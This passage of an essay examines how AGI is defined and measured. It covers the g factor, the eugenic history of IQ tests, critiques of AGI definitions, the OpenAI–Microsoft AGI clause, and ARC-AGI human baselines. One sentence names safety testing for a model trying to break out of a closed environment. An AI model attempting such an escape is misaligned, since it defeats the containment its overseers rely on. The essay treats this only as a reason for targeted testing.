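Chilson and Schwitzgebel think much discussion of AI assumes that all intelligences belong on a single line, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. Psychologists have a reason for placing *people* on such a line. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a common factor, *g*, contributed to their performance in all of them.

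In the simplest version, each test score combines a common part with a part of its own, as in the example of the ten abilities, but some tests depend on the common part more than others:

scoreᵢ = aᵢ · g + eᵢ

The number aᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. If scores and *g* have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a's. Suppose a is 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Researchers work backwards from the correlations, using factor analysis to estimate how much each test depends on a common factor.

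The correlations are among the best-established findings in psychology, but critics cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that many different causal structures could produce them. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed how in 1916. If a mind had 100 small, unconnected abilities, each test might draw on 50 of them, and any two tests might share 25. Half of what determines one score would then also help determine the other, so every pair of tests would correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though this mind would have no general ability.

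One response is to use *g* only as a summary of how people's scores go together, without claiming that it names anything in the brain. A summary can still be useful, and test scores predict school results fairly well, but a summary can't explain those results. If *g* is only a name for the pattern, saying that a girl does well at both algebra and French because of her high *g* adds nothing.

Some researchers have looked for a similar factor in machines. *Defining Intelligence* describes AGI as reflecting the variance shared by AI systems' scores on different tests. It concludes that current methods of training and testing are more likely to produce "artificial achievement" than intelligence, because a system can do well on a test by training for it. Scores on different tests would also rise together across models, regardless of how the models worked internally, because larger models with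 more training usually do better at nearly everything. Finding a common factor across a hundred chatbots wouldn't show that any one of them was generally intelligent, just as correlations among children's test scores don't show that a particular child is clever.

The test that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed also comes from this tradition, since its ten abilities are based on a theory that psychologists developed using factor analysis. But it reports a separate score for each ability, so a reader who distrusts *g* can ignore the total.

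### Intelligence tests and eugenics

The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Within a few years, American eugenicists were using translated versions to decide who shouldn't have children. They wanted to improve the population by controlling reproduction, and test scores made their decisions seem scientific.

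In the 1920s Virginia chose a young woman named Carrie Buck to test its new compulsory sterilisation law. Examiners had given her a mental age of nine and her mother a mental age of just under eight. The state classified both as "feeble-minded", although Buck's school record was ordinary. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1927, and the state sterilised her. Over the twentieth century, American states did the same to more than 60,000 people.

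Intelligence tests also influenced the arguments over immigration. The American army tested about 1.7 million recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to argue that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were less intelligent than those from the north. Some of the questions were about American brands and baseball players, which a recent immigrant from Sicily had little chance of answering. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930. He had mistaken performance on a particular set of tasks for general ability, which is the mistake Majumdar warns against.

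Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list more recent criticisms. A teacher's low expectations and a child's fear of confirming a stereotype can both affect the child's score, although later experiments have often failed to reproduce the stereotype effect. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable quantity, was whatever the tests tested. Checking one intelligence test against another can show that the two agree, but not that either measures what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

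### The definition in the "Sparks" paper

This history came up again in 2023, when Microsoft researchers argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. In *Linda Gottfredson*, Bjarnason (2023) pointed out that the paper built on a definition by Gottfredson, a psychologist whom the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights group, profiles among extremists.

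The definition comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement first printed in the *Wall Street Journal*. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It also suggested that differences in average IQ between racial groups might be partly genetic, a view that mainstream scientists now reject. Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 didn't answer. The Southern Poverty Law Center reported that 20 of the signers had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a white supremacist organisation.

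A reader could fairly object to an AI paper that presented this statement as the consensus of the field, since fewer than half of the people Gottfredson approached signed it. But the sentence defining intelligence doesn't mention race, heredity or IQ, and someone with the opposite politics could have written it. Replacing the citation would remove the endorsement without affecting any of the experiments on GPT-4. A critic of the paper could also use the definition, since GPT-4 was a poor match for the part about learning from experience because its weights didn't change as people used it.

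### The values in a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on who wrote a definition. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like "healthy", because people who call behaviour intelligent are both describing it and approving of it. Anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having. The researchers think designers of AGI tests often do so without acknowledging it.

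Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that existing models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the two men, given the flaws they admitted in these models, are ranking fluent translation and programming above arithmetic and accuracy without giving a reason. Someone who wanted a model for accounting might well rank arithmetic and accuracy higher.

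They also question the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. By that definition, a machine that covered the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent, despite its absurd aim. A different definition might include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Developers who adopted it might try to build machines that could question their instructions, which the usual definition gives them no reason to do. Most tests also leave out group intelligence, though a laboratory or a court can often solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

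*Stop treating 'AGI'* cites Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of false neutrality. The formula doesn't mention people or any human task, but it does contain choices. It gives more weight to simple environments and counts reward as the only measure of success, and neither choice follows from mathematics alone.

Test results are still not a matter of opinion. Doctors who disagree about what health is can agree on a patient's blood pressure, and people with very different values can agree on Astra's score in a computer-use test. Their values matter when they decide whether computer use should count towards general intelligence, or whether the score is high enough. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider this a flaw. They want people who define general intelligence to state their values, and they want people likely to suffer from AI to have some say, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.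 That seems a sensible way to choose a threshold for a law, but it wouldn't help much in finding out whether a given model meets it.

### Is AGI itself a eugenic idea?

The most severe version of the historical criticism is about the people who want AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They claim that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that developers talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

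Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideals came from, it doesn't follow that AGI is impossible or that a test of it is inaccurate. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the modern statistics of correlation, but correlation is still a valid method, and researchers now use it to study discrimination. The same reasoning applies to *g*. The misuse of test scores was a terrible wrong, but people who do well on one cognitive test still tend to do well on others.

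The history does give people a reason to check a measure carefully before they rely on it. The examiners who assessed Carrie Buck could have compared her score with her school record. The equivalent for an AGI test is to ask who chose the tasks and how people plan to use the result.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they say that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety the way engineers test a system with a specific application. They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead. An engineer can specify what a braking system must do and test it in those conditions, but no one can list everything that people might ask of a general system. This is a strong argument against claiming that a general system is safe in all uses. It is a weaker argument that testing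 is pointless, because developers can still check for particular dangers, such as a model trying to break out of a closed environment.

Disability scholars are concerned with how the comparison affects people. Rua M. Williams argues in *Disabling Intelligences* (2025, reviewed by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme) that eugenics separated worthy from unworthy life and that AI is now separating "worthy and unworthy minds". Williams objects to automation that employers impose and that devalues workers along with their work, but doesn't reject all new technology.

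Scoring a machine doesn't by itself rank people, but several AGI tests need human scores for comparison. A reader of the percentile scores that Burnell and colleagues propose could easily conclude that a machine at the 60th percentile has a better mind than six people in ten, and then that those people matter less. No test result supports the second conclusion, because a person's claim to medical care or a vote doesn't depend on outscoring other people or machines.

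## Whether the threshold has moved, and who gains from where it lies

People who think general intelligence is the wrong measure can still ask whether others have applied it honestly. A common complaint is that sceptics raise the threshold for AGI whenever a machine gets close to it. This is a claim about history, so it can be tested against dated texts.

A friend of the Scientific American writer Deni Ellis Béchard told him that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The friend is probably right about their first impression after an hour's conversation, but they might have thought differently after relying on a model for a month. Researchers' writings from before they knew what the machines would do are better evidence of whether the threshold has moved.

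### What people asked for, in order

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, who needs no special skill, then says which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

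Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, defined "general intelligent action" much more broadly in 1976, as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". Such a system would act appropriately in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems that could rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, in addition to its industrial and military tasks. Nilsson argued in 2005 for systems that could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform".

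OpenAI's Charter came next, in April 2018, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The table lists the main definitions since then.

| Date | Source | Comparison group | Tasks | Change in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | An ordinary person | Typed conversation | Starting point |
| 1976 | Newell and Simon | People in general | Any real situation | Raised, from talking to acting |
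| 1997 | Gubrud | The human brain | Nearly all industrial and military work | More precise about tasks, raised on speed |
| 2005 | Nilsson | Paid workers | Learning any job | More precise, and allows for training |
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Raised in level, lowered in breadth |
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues' Competent level | The median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | Lowered, and more precise |
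| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | More precise |
| 2025 | Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | All typical cognitive tasks | Lowered in level, stricter about exceptions |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | A human, without perfection | Almost all cognitive tasks | Lowered |
| 2026 | Burnell and colleagues | Adults with an upper secondary education | Ten mental faculties | More precise |

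Some of these verdicts are debatable, because a threshold can rise in one respect and fall in another. The Charter requires a machine to do better than people, so one that only equalled them at every job would meet Nilsson's threshold but not the Charter's. A machine that beat people at 60% of valuable work and was useless at the rest would meet the Charter's threshold but fall short of Nilsson's.

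The record of formal definitions gives little support to the idea that researchers defined AGI to keep machines out. The threshold rose most between 1950 and 1976, when no program was close to passing Turing's test. Nobody in 1976, 1997 or 2005 could have chosen a definition to exclude language models. Since 2018, researchers have mostly dropped requirements, such as having a body or outperforming humans, or stated them more precisely.

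Other texts give the complaint more support. In their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin admitted that "general intelligence" was not fully well defined. They loosely described AGI as solving a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learning to solve new ones, with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. Current language models meet much of that description. A critic can therefore use it to argue that the threshold has risen since 2007, though anyone who starts from Nilsson can reply that no machine has ever reached the threshold.

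Some people do now set requirements that aren't in the table. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. None of the ten definitions limits how much a machine may read. But this requirement also predates the chatbots. Huxiu notes that François Chollet equated intelligence with efficient learning in 2019.

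The threshold has risen more clearly in everyday speech. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Even a machine that met Nilsson's old standard would disappoint them.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people do this to preserve humanity's distinction.

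Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is an example of the threshold moving. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. By the time Kasparov played Deep Blue in the 1990s, Hofstadter had decided that a machine could play great chess without deep thought.

He had a good reason to change his mind. He had taken skill at chess as a sign of other abilities, but a machine now played chess well without having them, so chess skill was no longer reliable evidence of those abilities.

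IQ tests can mislead in the same way. In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written as part of an undergraduate project, that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as finding the next number in a series, and could do nothing else. Anyone who had set a score of 100 as the threshold for machine intelligence would have been wise to abandon that threshold.

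The Turing test isn't another example of a moved threshold, because one objection to it is decades older than the chatbot that passed. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025 and hardly anyone noticed. This could look like a sudden loss of interest, but the philosopher Ned Block had published a version of Maudlin's look-up table objection in 1981. The charge of moving the threshold is fairer against someone who accepted the test until 2025 and found its faults only afterwards.

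People can also lower the threshold after seeing the results. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines to keep them apart, while AI companies now try to erase it. A company that calls its latest model AGI without saying which standard the model has met invites the same suspicion as a critic who invents a new test.

### Have Marcus's criteria changed?

Marcus says that other people have changed their criteria for AGI and he hasn't. He first gave his definition in May 2023. He writes that Goertzel and Legg approved it then, and that Peter Voss, who may have come up with the term AGI independently, was also content with it.

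The wording has stayed the same, but the performance it requires can change, because "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" could refer to a typical person or to a Nobel laureate. The tasks he uses as examples have changed. At about that time, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis offered Elon Musk a bet on tasks that included understanding films and novels, translating mathematical proofs, and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. The later bet with Brundage keeps the films, novels and proofs, drops the kitchen, and adds the prize-standard book, screenplay and discovery. Dropping the kitchen helps a machine without a body, while the additions make the list harder. Brundage agreed to the tasks, so the changes aren't evidence of bad faith.

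Marcus also gets some of the history backwards. He cites OpenAI's February 2023 description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", says there has been "mission creep" ever since, and gives the Charter's economic definition as an example. But the Charter is almost five years older than that description.

His objection to the economic definition doesn't depend on the date. A company could replace every worker with a different special-purpose program. That would transform the economy, but none of the programs would be general.

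### Getting close to a vague destination

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the pursuit of AGI to a long drive, on which the driver needs a more precise destination as she gets closer. A driver leaving Boston for Chicago can head west, but once she reaches the suburbs she needs an address, because continuing west will soon take her past her destination.

In 2007 no existing program satisfied either Nilsson's definition or Goertzel and Pennachin's, so nobody had to choose between them. A model like Astra may satisfy one and not the other. This explains some of the disagreement, even if nobody has moved the threshold. A critic who now asks for a more detailed definition may seem to be adding a requirement, but the old definition was never detailed enough to settle whether such a model qualifies.

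Vagueness also costs more when money depends on the answer, as OpenAI and Microsoft found.

### The AGI clause

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it. OpenAI needed money for computing and planned to raise some by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, but the deal did not cover AGI itself. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, and that the purpose was to fund its work on AGI.

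The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That is almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI published the Charter 15 months before it announced Microsoft's investment, so it probably did not choose those words to gain an advantage over Microsoft.

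Someone still had to decide when a system met the definition. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's account of its own structure, under which its board "determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences cover only technology that predates AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make.

In December 2024 the news site The Information, relying on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported a very different test. According to its account, which Willison quotes, an undisclosed agreement from 2023 said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Marcus objects that the iPhone would have been AGI long ago by this standard. The test could also exclude a machine that can do everything a person can, since such a machine might earn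 very little if rivals sold cheap copies of it. It makes sense as a contract term, though, because it would have protected Microsoft from losing its rights before the technology could generate the profits investors were due.

By the summer of 2025 the two companies were in difficult negotiations. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal and others, says that OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed a self-declared AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

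OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

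If a hypothetical company with $30 billion in annual revenue owed its partner 20% of that revenue until the panel decided that AGI had been reached, a decision two years earlier would save the company $12 billion. Yet The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, published its criteria or stated what AGI meant.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but they didn't state the definition. If it was still the reported profit test, it had become harder to apply because Microsoft's maximum profit was no longer a fixed sum. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports that the 2025 restructuring had removed the cap on Microsoft's returns.

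Two months later the companies replaced the condition with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied.

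| Date | What depended on AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights to new technology | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | The same rights, once systems could earn about $100 billion | Not public |
| October 2025 | Exclusive rights, revenue payments and access to research methods | OpenAI, with a panel to verify |
| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | No one needs to |

Brockman later seemed to confirm this. Huxiu reports that when a journalist at the September briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. He said it was now more of a concept for the company's mission, or a spiritual one.

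### Who gains from an early or late date

Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Elon Musk, who owns OpenAI's rival xAI, also had a reason to want AGI declared early. Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) reports that his lawsuit against OpenAI sought a legal finding on whether its models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI. Because Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI excluded AGI, a finding that they were could have helped him challenge those agreements.

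The trial didn't settle whether GPT-4 was close to AGI. The Information reports that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and kept the lawyers to the question of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

Brockman's declaration in September doesn't appear to have brought OpenAI any contractual benefit, because the clause had ended more than four months earlier. Escaping Microsoft is therefore an outdated explanation for the declaration. OpenAI still had other things to gain, since a claim to have built AGI attracts investors and customers, and Observer had reported in April that the company was expected to go public within the year. Jensen Huang also stands to gain from such a claim, because his company sells the processors on which OpenAI trained the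 model.

AI companies can also gain from a later date for AGI. Fortune suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might be avoiding the term because it was so loaded and could frighten people. A company that says it has reached AGI may face stricter regulation and may find it harder to raise money for a goal it claims to have achieved, so companies might prefer to keep saying that AGI is close but not yet here.

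OpenAI can also choose a new goal. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the company's contract with Microsoft still depended on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. That would again let the company decide whether it had reached its target.

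Critics also have something at stake. Marcus has built a reputation on doubting claims like Brockman's, and his bet with Brundage is still open. Agüera y Arcas works for a company that sells language models. He also announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, which gives him a reason to welcome later evidence that he was right. Huxiu remarks that the people who set the standard for AGI are often the people whose systems are judged by it, but doesn't accuse them of a conspiracy, because they also know the systems best.

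### Motive and error

None of these interests shows that a definition is wrong. Nadella stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI, but he was still right that a company shouldn't certify its own milestone. The profit test would be a bad definition of intelligence even if the people who wrote it had no stake in it, because a product like the iPhone could pass. The fault in the 2025 panel was that outsiders couldn't tell how it would decide, and they could see this fault without knowing what either company wanted.

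The motive behind a claim matters more when outsiders can't check it. If a company chooses the tests, runs them and announces the result, its financial interest is a good reason to wait for someone else to repeat them. That interest hardly matters if the company publishes the model and anyone can run the tests.

Motive can help explain why somebody changes a definition, but the change has to be shown first. In September Brockman gave his personal view that AGI was here, without showing that Astra met the standard in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Whatever his reasons, he used a looser test than the Charter's.

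## How the choice of comparison group changes the result

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had published two human scores, 60% and 100%, both based on the same few hundred testers. Opus 5 did far better than people if compared with the first score, but worse if compared with the second.

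### Two human scores for one set of puzzles

A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. One puzzle requires cutting out a framed area, resizing some loose shapes and fitting each into the hole that matches it. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge.

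In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* describes them as members of the general public and places the study in San Diego. Their jobs and their experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles varied widely, but none of these differences clearly predicted how well they did.

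ARC Prize (2025) gives 60% as the panel's average, with two attempts allowed at each puzzle. The 100% figure means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, not that any one person scored 100%. The average participant tried about 33 test grids, while a full evaluation set has 120 puzzles.

The selection process also guaranteed the 100% figure, because the researchers dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. If ten people try a puzzle and each has the same chance *p* of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

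| Chance that one person solves the puzzle | Chance that it stays in the test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% |

A puzzle that only one person in five can solve would therefore probably stay in. A test of only such puzzles would still count as one that "humans" solve completely, though the average person would score 20%. The rule is sensible as quality control, since a puzzle that two people solve independently must have an answer people can find. But we can learn very little from it about how well a typical person does.

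Even the average human score depends on which puzzles are counted and how the results are averaged. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test grids they tried, including those from puzzles that were later dropped. For the final puzzles, they report 66% when they pool all the attempts and 75% when they average the success rates of individual puzzles. A model that scored 64% would beat the first of these averages but not the other two.

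Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, and how that compares with people again depends on the comparison group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, so Opus 5 falls halfway between them. *H-ARC* (2024) tested paid online workers on the public puzzles, and they averaged 60.2% with two attempts and 64.2% with three. Opus 5 is far above those averages but just below the workers' combined result, since at least one worker solved 97.8% of the puzzles within two attempts. These comparisons are rough because the groups had different puzzles. ARC Prize's launch table also lists the workers' three-attempt average of 64.2% among scores that are supposed to allow only two attempts.

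The people in these studies were also seeing the puzzles for the first time, but the models may not have been. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next test, argues that leading models had probably trained on many puzzles of the same kind, whether or not their developers intended it. ARC Prize's prompt represented colours as numbers without explaining the code, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. To compare people with such a model after practice, researchers would have to let the people practise too.

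### What "humans solve 100%" means in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize tested 486 people at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it, so "Humans solve 100%" again describes people's combined results.

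The individual results are much lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did, although four more got stuck on the last of its nine levels. The hidden games, which ARC Prize uses to score models, are harder.

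A model's score doesn't depend only on how many levels it finishes. ARC Prize also compares the number of actions it took on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. If *h* is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them, while the people had to stop after 30 minutes.

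At launch the baseline was even stricter, because *h* came from the second-best of the ten players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the time that people and machines weren't being scored on the same scale. ARC Prize later switched to the median, partly because one player's lucky early choice could set the baseline.

The commenter momom2 objects that the median still leaves out everyone who failed. Invented results for a single level show how much excluding them matters.

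| Player | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 115% |
| B | 24 | 115% |
| C, who sets the baseline | 30 | 100% |
| D | 40 | 56% |
| E | 60 | 25% |
| Five players who don't finish | n/a | 0% each |
| Average of all ten | | 41% |

On this level, "human performance" is 100% by definition, but the average human scores 41%. If anything, the measure gives ordinary people low scores, though momom2 also accuses ARC Prize of designing it to guarantee high human scores. The high human figure comes from a different measure, the share of games that at least two people finished.

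OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The post doesn't show the calculation, and a low human score makes OpenAI's models look better. But the estimate is plausible, since more than half of the plays ended with the game unfinished. Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably score >90%" is much harder to reconcile with those records.

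### Astra against the average tester and the median finisher

GPT-6 Astra's results can now be compared with the average tester, who scored about 48%, or with the median person who completed each level, whose score is 100% by definition. ARC Prize tested Astra with its Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Astra's settings | Score | Against the average tester | Against the median finisher |
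|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, low effort | 17.5% | Probably below | Below |
| Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | Above | Below |
| Provider Adapter, high effort | 99.9% | Above | About equal |

Astra played the hidden games, but OpenAI's estimate is for the easier public ones, so the average tester would probably have scored below 48% on Astra's games. This strengthens the two "above" verdicts and makes the "probably below" verdict less certain. The 62.7% is the most useful result here because someone can truthfully call it better than the average person or worse than a human, depending on which people it is compared with.

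ARC Prize also compared Astra with the median finisher level by level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Its overall score in that run was 98.6%, slightly lower than at high effort. The foundation had expected that even machines that could finish the games would need more exploration than people. It now says that Astra has surpassed people on this measure, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

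The Provider Adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, though neither harness matches the conditions in San Francisco. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and Astra could do that only with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness let Astra keep written notes, but the human players had no scratch pad. Forgetting one's reasoning after every move is probably a bigger handicap than having no notes.

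The Standard harness is more useful for comparing one company's model with another's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses. Better memory also helped the older model. On the public games, it scored 13.3% with the official software and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. It then trailed the average tester by ten points instead of 35.

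François Chollet accepted such settings in a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He allows general features that any customer can use, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost, but he rules out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. This rule is reasonable because a person also brings a general-purpose memory to the game but no instructions for playing it.

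### The well-educated adult

The ARC figures at least come from people who took the test. The standard in *A Definition of AGI*, the "well-educated adult", is a description of a person. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities ten points so that breadth counts for more than brilliance in one area, and the table in which they score GPT-4 and GPT-5 has no row for a human. (Gary Marcus, who wanted an AGI to be more reliable than people are, is one of the paper's authors.)

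We can roughly estimate the highest score a blind or deaf adult could get. We assume that each person earns every point that doesn't depend on the missing sense, and that the examiner provides braille or sign language where this doesn't change what an item measures. For simplicity, we also assume that the parts of each ability count equally.

A blind adult loses all ten points for vision. Working memory has four parts, for text, sound, images and combinations of these, so she loses 2.5 points for images and perhaps another 2.5 for combinations. She loses about 1.1 more because one of the nine parts of long-term memory storage involves recalling a visual design. One of the ten parts of speed involves moving a mouse pointer to a target, which she can't do, and she may also lose points for searching, comparing and reading at speed. A deaf adult loses the ten points for hearing and between 2.5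 and five for working memory.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Blind adult, at most | Deaf adult, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 5 to 7.5 | 5 to 7.5 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
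| Vision | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6 to 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **About 80 to 85** | **85 to 87.5** |

These are the highest possible scores for someone who gets full marks on everything else. They leave out smaller losses, such as failing to name a celebrity from a photograph, and different weights within an ability would change the totals a little. Someone both blind and deaf could reach about 70. Real adults would score lower, with or without a disability, because few people can do everything on the list.

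Hendrycks and colleagues designed the framework for machines and don't intend it for scoring people, so a blind historian's score of 85 is not a judgment of her. But a machine with exactly her abilities would score 15 points short of AGI.

GPT-5's score of 57 is still well below all these ceilings, and its zero for storing memories has nothing to do with sight or hearing. The 57 doesn't measure how far the model was from a typical adult, because that would require giving typical adults the test. The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't include Astra.

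### How well adults read and calculate

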